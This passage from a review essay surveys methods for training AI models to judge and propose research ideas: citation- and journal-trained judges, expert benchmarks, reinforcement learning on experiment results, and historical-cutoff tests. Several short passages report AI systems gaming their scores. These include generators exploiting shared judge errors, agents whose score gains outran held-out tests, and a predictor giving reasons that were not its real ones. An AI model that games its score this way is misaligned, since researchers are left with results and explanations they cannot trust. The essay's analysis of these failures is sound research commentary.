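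Finally, a model may be able to use lessons from one field in another, which *Learning to Play* describes as a way to avoid learning each new task from scratch. Some lessons should apply widely, such as that an improvement seen in a single run often shrinks when someone repeats it. Others are specific to one field, such as which solvent damages a particular electrode. Oliver Sourbut describes researchers who have to relearn much of their taste when they change fields. Similarly, a model that has read about thousands of fields might start work in a new one with better habits than a novice but still need results from that field to choose well.

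### Which decisions volume favors

The table gives rough judgments for different research decisions, assuming that the records have useful outcome labels.

| Decision | One scientist's experience | Experience available to a model | Advantage from volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next small AI experiment | Hundreds or thousands of results | Tens of thousands of new results within days | Strongly favors AI |
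| Ranking similar ideas on a well-studied topic | Mostly papers read on that topic | Nearly all public papers on it, plus related topics | Favors AI |
| Responding to surprises at the laboratory bench | Tens of thousands of small lessons | Few, unless the laboratory records them | Favors people |
| Choosing between topics | A few topics known well | Thousands of topics | Favors AI, but by less than the number of papers suggests |
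| Choosing a multiyear research program | Perhaps six completed programs | Many histories, but few close comparisons | Unclear |
| Planning the largest training runs | Very few results | Very few results | Little for either |

A single project can involve several of these decisions. The battery director might sensibly rely on a model to rank 50 similar additives, since it has read far more about them than anyone in the laboratory. If the top-ranked additive then turns the electrolyte an unexpected color, the chemist who has seen hundreds of failed cells may still be better at deciding whether to stop the test.

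## Training on what scientists prefer

Most research ideas never get a result as clear as a cycle count or a checked proof. But colleagues, editors and researchers writing later papers give opinions on many of them, and several groups have trained models to predict those opinions instead.

### Opinions, decisions and citations

An expert who compares two proposals judges them before anyone has done the work, as a laboratory must when it chooses a project. Experts' time is expensive, though, so datasets of these comparisons are small. Journal editors decide after the research is finished, and they judge its execution and writing along with the idea. But they make these decisions as part of their ordinary work, and the published papers are a free record of what they accepted.

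Citations come later still, and from many people. A chemist who cites a paper on electrode coatings may have tried the coating and found that it worked, or may cite the paper only because everyone else does. Citations therefore partly reflect the outcome and partly the community's opinion, whereas a cycle count would be the same even if every chemist disliked the coating.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, defend this verdict as a standard by citing David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, prefer editors' decisions. They object that citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't available to a reviewer deciding whether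 an idea is worth pursuing. Citations also favor crowded fields, where many groups are ready to cite a paper even if they would soon have found the same result themselves.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. It trains one model to judge papers and then uses that model to train another to propose ideas.

They began with 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield that were published around the same time, since older papers have had more time to collect citations. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

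The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. Its reward is

r = 1 if it names the more-cited paper, and 0 otherwise

During training, the model answers each question eight times, and each answer's reward is compared with the average of the eight. If six answers are right, training makes those six somewhat more likely and the two wrong ones much less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the question provides no training signal.

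Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 held-out pairs of papers, counting an answer as correct only if the judge chose the right paper whichever one came first. Citation training raised the main model, which has 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%, and a one-point difference on 1,000 pairs means little. So citation training brought a fairly small model up to the level of a leading one, but the leading one had already reached about that level through general training. The test pairs were also fairly easy, because one paper always had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more.

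Some smaller models improved far more, one of them from 5.3% to 61.9%, but those gains are misleading. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so before training that model must often have chosen by position or failed to give a usable answer. Much of its improvement may have had nothing to do with judging research.

The judge also did better on questions it had not trained on. Training only on computer science raised its accuracy from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics. The full version improved from 65.0% to 70.6% on 160 pairs of biology preprints, and from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two submissions to a machine-learning conference had received better review scores. Those submissions came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's scores, so most reviewers would have found the difference obvious. The judge still outperformed the untrained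 model on papers from 2025.

A judge could do well by recognizing famous laboratories or fashionable topics. To check this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer science professor and published in the same subfield and quarter. They built another 245 pairs with very similar titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. Author, institution and broad topic therefore can't explain most of the gain, although a fashionable method within a topic still might.

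A more basic limitation is that abstracts usually report results, so the judge's input often includes how the research turned out. Taste is a judgment made before anyone knows the outcome. The judge would probably be less accurate on proposals.

### Generating ideas the judge prefers

The second model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up idea. It writes several ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other in a round-robin tournament. The reward for idea i is its share of wins:

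r(i) = [1 / (G − 1)] × Σ s(i, j), summed over the other ideas j

Here G is the number of ideas, and s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j and 0 if it doesn't. In a tournament of eight ideas, an idea that beats five of the others gets a reward of 0.71. The average reward in every tournament is 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are, so the generator learns which of its ideas the judge prefers but not whether any of them is worth pursuing.

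When Tong and colleagues trained the larger generator using a judge trained on citations, its ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. With a judge that had no citation training, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain over 50% therefore came from optimizing for a language model's existing preferences, and citation training added 8.5 points.

The evidence that these ideas are better is weak, because three other language models picked the winners and nobody carried out the research. The three models predicted which of two papers would have more citations, the same task the judge was trained on. Their majority vote is right on 84.4% of the pairs of published papers, but the generator was trained to score well with a similar judge, so its ideas may exploit errors that the four models share. The instructions also called for an abstract in the style of a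 typical academic paper, which may encourage confident claims about results that nobody has obtained.

### Models trained on journals' decisions

Gong and colleagues had a language model condense social science articles into pitches of 120 to 150 words, without findings, authors or journal names. Experts had sorted the journals into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and Gong and colleagues labeled each pitch with the tier of the journal that published the article. They then fine-tuned several models (continued their training) on a few thousand labeled pitches per field to predict a pitch's tier, and tested them on articles published after June 2025.

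Eleven leading models averaged 31.1% on 120 management pitches, where guessing would score 25%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches without a tie, and the vote of 174 junior researchers scored 40.8%. The best fine-tuned model, with only four billion parameters, reached 59.2%. In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

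These figures overstate how much better the fine-tuned models judge ideas. Six of the 11 leading models never placed a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. Such a model may rank ideas fairly well but misplace the boundaries between tiers, which the fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of examples. The gap was much smaller when the models only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier.

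| Model | Exact tier (guessing: 25%) | Better of two pitches (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 31.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 77.3% |

The editors may have had the same difficulty. They agreed on the exact tier at a rate barely better than chance, but they agreed moderately on the order. They were also rating the quality of the idea, while the label recorded where the finished article appeared. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that poor execution can put a strong idea in a weaker journal, so even a perfect judge of ideas would get some labels wrong.

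The fine-tuned models may partly recognize journals by their usual subjects. The management tiers contain only three to six journals each, and a model could learn that pitches about a certain subject tend to come from a lower tier. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, models without fine-tuning would do better than chance. But those models had no examples linking the cues to the tiers. The transfer tests are more informative. Much of what the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 learned applied only to management, since its accuracy averaged only 37.9% on the other seven fields. When the pitches were cut to two or three sentences, its accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

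A laboratory might find the models' confidence more useful than their average accuracy. The fine-tuned models' most confident 10% of predictions were right 94.6% of the time, on average across the eight fields. The editors' confidence didn't reliably indicate when they were right.

Reinforcement learning with written reasoning, similar to Tong and colleagues' method, reached only 40.3% in management. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment is tacit, so a model can learn it more easily from examples than by reasoning. The citation judge also writes out its reasoning and performs well, but it had 160 times as many examples and an easier question.

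Language models can predict more from a complete paper than from a pitch. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that finance papers a model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years. The score's predictive power came from the model's judgments of correctness and exposition, and authors' reputations didn't explain it. But these are mostly qualities of finished work, which someone choosing a project can't yet see.

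### Direct comparisons by experts

TASTE, the benchmark from Baig and colleagues at Anthropic, uses judgments made before the research begins. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

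At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Some disagreements had come from misreading a proposal, and others from different views about whether a technique would work. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%. A stricter method, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

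The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Nearly all the others did no better than chance. One reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions.

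Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but reasoning gave GPT-5.5 no advantage in Gong and colleagues' tests. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences had mixed results. The models often learned crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

None of these models had been trained on the researchers' comparisons, and 92 pairs would be far too few for ordinary fine-tuning. TASTE is therefore evidence that taste in AI safety research doesn't come automatically with general ability, but it doesn't show whether models could learn it from more comparisons.

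### Learning one researcher's taste

A developer can also treat disagreement among experts as something to learn, by training a separate model for each researcher. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD students each rate the same 2,000 research ideas, from −2 for strong dislike to 2 for strong liking. They trained a reward model on each student's ratings and used it to train a small idea generator for that student. The generator's reward is

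R = taste score − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

The quality penalties apply to ideas that are unfaithful to earlier work, unoriginal, impractical, unimportant or incoherent. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, so the generator can't raise its score by sounding persuasive.

The two students' reward models picked the idea their own student preferred in 77% and 80% of pairs. When Gu and colleagues swapped the models, each still got 75% right, so most of what the models had learned was taste that the students shared. Reward models trained on the ratings of three language models predicted the students' choices with only 46% to 67% accuracy, although they also received different inputs. The students' shared taste apparently wasn't just what any language model would prefer.

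The students preferred their own generator's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, too few comparisons to rule out chance. The quality penalties had a much clearer effect. When Gu and colleagues trained a generator for one of the language models without them, that model preferred the full system's ideas to the new generator's in 69 of 76 comparisons. A learned taste score evidently needs other checks when a generator is trained to maximize it. As in the citation study, nobody carried out the ideas.

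In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed only 15 comparisons from each of seven quantum researchers, which is much less to ask of a senior scientist than rating 2,000 ideas. Their system scores proposals on six criteria, including novelty and generality. It starts with a shared model of how people weigh these criteria, then adjusts the weights for each researcher and adds rules for particular circumstances.

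On a measure that gives more weight to confident choices, the shared model scored 0.680 and the personalized models scored 0.693, a difference of about one pair out of the 70 test pairs. Personalization may still matter where researchers clearly differ. Two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals, and the full system predicted more of these choices than one that adjusted only the weights. When Fan and colleagues started from Tong and colleagues' citation judge instead of their own shared model, the personalized score was 0.644, so the starting point mattered at least as much as personalization.

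In a trial with 20 researchers from several fields, the personalized ranking did better than a language model that read each researcher's activity record. Researchers engaged more with the personalized system's choice in 68% of cases where the two systems suggested different proposals and engagement differed. This result is useful for a reading assistant, but a researcher's interest in a proposal doesn't show that the research would succeed.

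### The ceiling on imitation

A model that copies people can do better than the people it copies. Most of Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists they imitated. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the moves in recorded chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data.

The network assigns a probability to each move, and Zhang and colleagues had it strongly favor the most probable ones. If most players find the right move and the others make different mistakes, the most probable move is the right one. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) compares this to the wisdom of crowds and states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated for it to work.

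Judges of research often make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge's rating of an idea is the sum of its true payoff, an error that all judges share and an error of the judge's own. If a model learns the average rating of n judges, then

correlation with payoff = 1 / √(1 + S + I / n)

S is the variance of the judges' shared error and I is the variance of each judge's own error, both relative to the variance of the payoff. If S is 1 and I is 2, a single judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the payoff, which gives a pairwise accuracy of 67%. Averaging the ratings of more judges can raise the correlation to at most 0.71, or 75% accuracy. If S is 0 and I is 3, a single judge is as accurate as in the first case, but the average of many judges' ratings approaches a perfect forecast.

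In this example, the judges with the lower ceiling also agree with one another more. Their ratings correlate at 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the judges who share no errors. High agreement can mean that judges see the same merits or that they have the same prejudices. Keeping only the cases where experts agree, as TASTE does, removes a lot of noise but may leave the shared errors in place.

Shared errors may well be large in science. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on publication records may inherit biases toward incremental work and dominant paradigms. After Palmer's 1954 study found no bacteria in stomach biopsies, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. A model trained on their preferences would have learned to rate that idea poorly too, and more training data would only have made the model more confident. Citations can eventually correct such a mistake,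 because researchers who test a neglected idea and find it works will cite it. But this may take decades, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first.

A model can be useful even if it never exceeds this ceiling. Gong and colleagues' best model in management costs about a tenth of a cent per 100 pitches, so a laboratory could screen 100,000 ideas for about a dollar and ask its experts to read only the most promising. But if the model reproduces the experts' prejudices, it will filter out good ideas that the experts would also have wrongly rejected, and the experts will never see them.

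The citation study and the journal study both score models against human judgments, so neither can show how much of the models' error people share. A model that perfectly reproduced a field's prejudices would get a perfect score. The battery laboratory could find out by training a model on its director's ratings, then comparing the model's ratings and the director's with the cycle counts of finished cells. If the model predicted the counts better than the director did, it would have averaged away some of the director's inconsistency. If both overrated the same kinds of coating, more of the director's ratings wouldn't help, and the laboratory would have to train the model on the cycle counts.

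## Training on how experiments turned out

A laboratory with cycle counts can train a model on them in two ways. It can use old results to teach the model to predict which of two ideas will score better, or it can test ideas the model proposes and reward the model for those that do well. Researchers have tried both methods mainly in AI research, where a computer can run and score experiments without manual lab work.

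### Predicting which idea will score better

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from AI papers and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes related earlier work. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. The same training raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%, perhaps because outcome labels help most when a model already knows a lot about recent research.

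Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs in language processing, with five voting on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen afterward using the same pairs, would have raised the human total to 27. The researchers spent about nine minutes per pair, so the comparison measures fairly quick judgment, and 45 pairs is a small sample. But the system faced a stricter standard, since it had to be right with each pair shown in both orders, while the researchers had to be right only once.

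The test closest to real use had 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with an existing method. Other researchers had spent over 100 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 pairs right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which list the scores of competing methods on a benchmark. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 20.1% to 77.1%, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. Part of the small model's gain came from learning to give the same answer whichever idea came first. It had also trained on other ideas from many of the leaderboards it was tested on, so it could have learned which kinds of method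 tend to do well on each.

That advantage disappeared on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Consistent guessing would score 50%, so these figures don't show that the training taught anything about which ideas work in other fields. The pairs were also harder, because they included near-ties. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the best version scored 67.5%, well above untrained GPT-4.1 but below the 77% that their own system achieved.

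Mule and colleagues also trained versions to explain their predictions, rewarding them mainly for the right answer. One version stopped giving reasons partway through training. Another often justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. This version did best on both outside tests. The explanations such a predictor gives may therefore not be the real reasons for its choices.

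A predictor saves the most work when an agent would otherwise run everything it thinks of. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that predicts which of its programs will do best, then runs its choice to check. The agent converged on a solution six times as fast as agents that relied on running their programs, and its results were 6% better.

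### Running the ideas and rewarding the results

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes an idea in ordinary language and returns a score. A language model drafts ten versions of the code changes the idea needs and revises any that don't fit the existing program. The system then uses one that fits. A scheduler finds free GPUs (the chips that train AI models), and a third component runs the experiment and uploads the results.

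The system worked on two research problems. The first was to improve pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict general text. Each run trained a small model for 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 / loss, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The second was to improve post-training, the later training that builds particular skills. Each run had a fixed time to teach a somewhat larger model to solve math problems, and the reward was the model's accuracy on a separate set of problems. In both cases, an idea that failed to run earned zero.

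Testing a post-training idea took one GPU, while testing a pre-training idea took eight GPUs for 25 minutes. That is 3.3 GPU-hours, which would cost about $7 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. This is cheap for an experiment, but reinforcement learning needs many experiments. Si and colleagues ran 128 pre-training ideas at a time on 1,024 GPUs. At the same assumed price, 68 such rounds would cost about $58,000.

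The rewards also depended on which model wrote the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas.

Si and colleagues then used the rewards to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. Its average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the post-training task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pre-training task. But the best idea in each round did not improve. Even after training, the average proposal scored below the unchanged programs, which would have earned 0.480 on post-training and 0.307 on pre-training.

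The whole improvement in pre-training could have come from fewer ideas failing to run. The share that ran rose from 63% to 80%. If every idea that ran had only matched the original program, that increase would have raised the average by as much as it actually rose.

The ideas also became much less varied. In the first pre-training round, 51 of the 128 proposals were versions of two simple changes. One replaced the network's method of rescaling its internal numbers with another standard one, and the other averaged copies of the model saved during training. By the last round, 119 of the 128 proposals were versions of these two changes. The model also reasoned for less time before answering. Ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so the training discouraged long reasoning.

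### Why average reward favors simple ideas

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes

average reward = Σ p(a) × R(a), summed over all ideas a

Here p(a) is the probability that the model proposes idea a, and R(a) is the average reward for that idea, counting failures as zero. The sum is highest when the model always proposes the idea with the highest R(a), so the formula does not reward variety.

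The pre-training reward especially favored cautious ideas. The original program had a loss of 3.255, which gave a reward of 0.307. The best idea that Si and colleagues found by any method had a loss of 3.141, which gave a reward of 0.318. The best idea therefore earned only 0.011 more than changing nothing, while a failed run earned 0.307 less. If the best idea had failed to run more than 3.5% of the time, its average reward would have been lower than that of an idea that always ran and improved nothing.

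A laboratory can usually discard its failures and keep its best result. Suppose that simple post-training ideas run 95% of the time and always reach 50% accuracy. Ambitious ideas run 40% of the time, and one in ten of those that run reaches 70% accuracy, while the rest reach 45%. The simple ideas have an average reward of 0.475 and the ambitious ones 0.19. But a batch of 256 ambitious ideas would contain about ten that reach 70%, while no simple idea would exceed 50%.

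Maximizing the average doesn't always lead to mediocre ideas. If one of the ambitious ideas reached 70% every time, it would have the highest average, and a model that proposed it often enough would learn to prefer it. But training can make ambitious proposals rare before the model has learned which of them are good. Exploration rules for bandit problems are meant to prevent this.

The model did learn from the results of its experiments. Si and colleagues wanted breakthroughs, but the reward largely measured whether an idea would run, so that is mostly what the model learned.

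Si and colleagues tried three remedies. Showing the model ideas from earlier rounds brought no significant improvement. Rewarding longer answers stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas kept the proposals varied, but their rewards were not clearly better than before. They stopped these runs early, so the remedies might have worked with more time or tuning.

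### Searching without retraining the model

Si and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps a record of every idea and its score. In each round, the model writes some proposals that combine or vary ideas that beat the original program, and others meant to differ from what it has already tried. The search starts with an even split and gradually shifts toward improving the successful ideas. A failed idea uses computing time but doesn't train the model to propose more cautious ideas, and a good one stays in the record even if nothing like it appears again for several rounds.

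Within ten rounds, the search raised post-training accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best solution from a Stanford graduate class given the same assignment reached 68.8%. In pre-training, the search cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The search used 500 ideas for post-training and 800 for pre-training, while reinforcement learning used more than 8,000 for each.

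This comparison of the two methods is confounded because the search used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all stronger than the Qwen model. A fairer test compared the search with asking GPT-5 for the same number of ideas and keeping the best. The search did better, so the model was making use of earlier results. However, Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while the other two models soon stopped.

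The winning post-training idea was also fairly modest. Sonnet tried a simpler version of the training method, which worked better in this setup, then adjusted the settings in later rounds. Si and colleagues did not test whether the best ideas would work on other data or at a larger scale.

A search can become repetitive even when nobody retrains the model. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit a training program and keep the edits that raise its score. Over 500 rounds, the agents kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the gains on that score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. The paper suggests that the models already favored adjusting settings such as the learning rate, and that keeping only edits that raised the score strengthened this preference.

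Their remedy favors neglected kinds of change, rejects near-repeats, and undoes recent edits when the score rises much faster than performance on a separate test. It reduced the loss of variety by 69%. Its main benefit was that more of the gains carried over to further tests that no part of the system had seen. That share rose by 84% in relative terms, although the agents' own scores didn't rise any faster.

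Anthropic reports a similar problem in its agents' research on using a weak model to supervise a strong one. The agents used about $18,000 of computing and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. More generally, agents that learn from a score may find ways to raise it without doing better research.

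### Rewarding the best result

Another way to prevent the collapse is to change what reinforcement learning maximizes. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on a single problem with an objective that gives extra weight to the best attempts. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes this objective in a form that, for one starting point, amounts to

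objective = (1/β) × log E[e^(β × reward)]

When β is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward the model can get. In the example above, the simple ideas had an average reward of 0.475 and the ambitious ones 0.19. With β at 20, the simple ideas score about 0.50 and the ambitious ones about 0.54, so training would favor the ambitious ones.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a high β made training unstable early on, while with a low β, later improvements had almost no effect on training, so their method adjusts β during training. The method also builds on earlier attempts, choosing among them with a formula much like AlphaGo Zero's. The main difference is that it scores each attempt by the best result that came from it instead of the average.

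They tested each part of the method on a contest to write the fastest GPU program for a calculation. The table shows the best running time under each combination. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| What training maximizes | Builds on earlier attempts? | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted toward best results, β adjusted | Yes | 1,203 |
| Weighted toward best results, β fixed | Yes | 1,484 |
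| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Weighted toward best results, β adjusted | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

Letting the model build on earlier attempts made the largest difference. Once it could, training on the average reward helped only slightly, while training that gave more weight to the best results cut the time by another 40%. Without earlier attempts, no kind of training helped much. These results come from only one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker combinations.

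The method suits problems where a program can score thousands of attempts cheaply on a continuous scale. A run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500, or two cents each, compared with an assumed $7 to test one of Si and colleagues' pre-training ideas. The model trains on a single problem to solve it, and nobody expects what it learns to help with the next one. The method is therefore a promising fix for the collapse, but weak evidence that a model can acquire research taste it could use on other problems.

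According to *CURIO* (2026), a high β may also discourage promising directions that currently earn low rewards. CURIO therefore adds a curiosity bonus, which rewards the model for choices whose effects on its internal state are hard to predict, though such choices aren't necessarily original ideas.

### Learning from experiment logs

Logs can record the error messages, partial results and changes of plan that papers leave out. Ryan Greenblatt's proposal to train AIs on experimental results would depend on records like these.

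*MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that reads a machine learning program and a description of its data, then predicts the program's output, including error messages, the training log and the final score. An agent can use these predictions to choose which of several programs to run, or to fix a bug before running anything. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gives models the task of predicting the logs of training runs, published or unpublished. A log contains many more measurements than a final score, but measurements from the same run are correlated, as are positions from the same game of Go.

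Research logs also record people's choices. Anthropic studied 129 research detours from sessions between January and March 2026, in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time, and preferred the newer Claude Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time.

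Selecting moments when the researcher chose badly favors the model, even if the two have equally good judgment. Suppose each chooses a good step 60% of the time, independently of the other. When the researcher chose badly, the model still chooses well 60% of the time and wins. In the other 40% of cases both choose badly, and if the judge splits those evenly, the model wins 80% of these comparisons. When the researcher chose well, the same model would win only 30%.

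Anthropic checked for bias in the judge by running the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' proposals in only about 20% of these cases. It therefore doesn't favor whatever a Claude model proposes, though it could still have a smaller bias.

Together, the two results give a rough idea of how the model might compare with researchers overall. If the two kinds of moments were equally common and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer the model's step 42% of the time. That figure would rise above half only if strong human moves made up less than about a third of the total. Both sets leave out moments when the researcher's choice was neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so the true figure could be quite different.

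The judge's hindsight may also exaggerate both results. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step, which led to a detour in the first set and worked in the second, but nobody had tried the model's proposals. An untested step can look better than one that failed and worse than one that succeeded. Training on these logs would have the same problem, because the model would learn from the actual results of the researchers' steps but only from the judge's opinion of the alternatives. When a step takes minutes, a company could run both the researcher's step and the model's alternative and record the results.

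## Training on the scientific record up to a past date

Most research takes too long for a model to practice on in real time, but a developer can use past research instead. The developer picks a historical cutoff, shows the model nothing from after that date, has it choose or propose research directions, and compares them with what scientists did next. For the battery laboratory, the cutoff might be the end of 2015. The model would read the electrolyte literature up to then and name the additives worth testing, and the laboratory could grade its list the same day using ten years of later papers.

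### Predicting thermoelectrics from old abstracts

*Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen et al., 2019) was an early test of this kind. It used word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers so that words found in similar contexts get similar lists. A compound's chemical formula counts as a word. If its numbers are close to those of "thermoelectric", a term for materials that turn heat into electricity, then scientists write about the compound much as they write about thermoelectrics, even if nobody has tested it as one.

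Tshitoyan and colleagues trained separate embeddings on 18 collections of abstracts, each ending before a different year from 2001 to 2018. From each collection, they took the 50 highest-ranked compounds that no abstract had yet linked to thermoelectrics. Within five years, scientists were on average eight times as likely to have studied one of these compounds as a random unstudied one. They were only three times as likely when the random compound had a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. The second comparison is fairer because a chemist would already know to look for a band gap.

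The top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009 included a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium. Researchers first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and by 2019 it was one of the best known. Two others took eight or nine years to appear in the literature, so a five-year test would count them as mistakes. Nobody had yet studied the last two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

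### Scoring proposals against later papers

Language models can write whole proposals, which are harder to score than a list of compounds. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to write proposals that resemble later papers. They started with papers from three leading AI conferences. For each paper, a language model extracted the research question, picked up to five earlier papers that had probably inspired the work, and reconstructed a proposal the authors might have started from. Wang and colleagues trained on 2,823 of these examples from 2024 and tested on 819 from 2025. The score for a new proposal is

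future alignment = highest match with any of the ten most similar later papers

where another language model rates each match. Training raised the largest model's average from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of its proposals with ones derived from published papers, and preferred the model's in 25 cases and the published ones in 25, with ten ties.

However, the research questions came from the 2025 papers themselves, so the models didn't have to find a promising problem. Before training, the same model scored 62.6 when it saw only the question, almost as high as when it also saw the earlier papers. The training therefore mainly taught the models how to approach a question someone else had chosen.

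In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the models more choice in what to propose. They collected the literature of four areas of AI research through 2025, along with 11,566 papers from the first eight months of 2026. Agents built on six language models searched the older literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Some agents received only a definition of the area, while others also received a topic, a list of popular tasks and methods, or access to other agents' proposals.

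Zhong and colleagues measured how closely the proposals matched the 2026 papers in their citations and ideas. They divided each idea into five parts (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan), and a language model judged whether two documents agreed on each part. Agreement counted for more on parts that papers rarely share. They set the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. The agents averaged about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of proposals reached half of it on either.

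The comparison somewhat favors the human authors, because in 2026 they could read one another's new work and the agents could not. Most of the comparisons also had far more papers than proposals, though the agents' scores rose only slightly when they wrote as many proposals as there were papers. None of the six models was among the strongest available by late 2026, so stronger ones might do better.

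The agents' proposals were closest to the papers in their problems and motivations, and rarely took the same approach. One 2026 paper dealt with language models that contain many specialized subnetworks and lose time loading the ones they need. Its method was to retrain the part of the model that picks subnetworks so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent working on the same problem proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting which subnetworks it would need, and loading them early. That may be a good idea, but the benchmark counts the approach as a miss. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) likewise found that strong models produce reasonable ideas, but over a narrower range than people do.

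### Choosing a project's next direction

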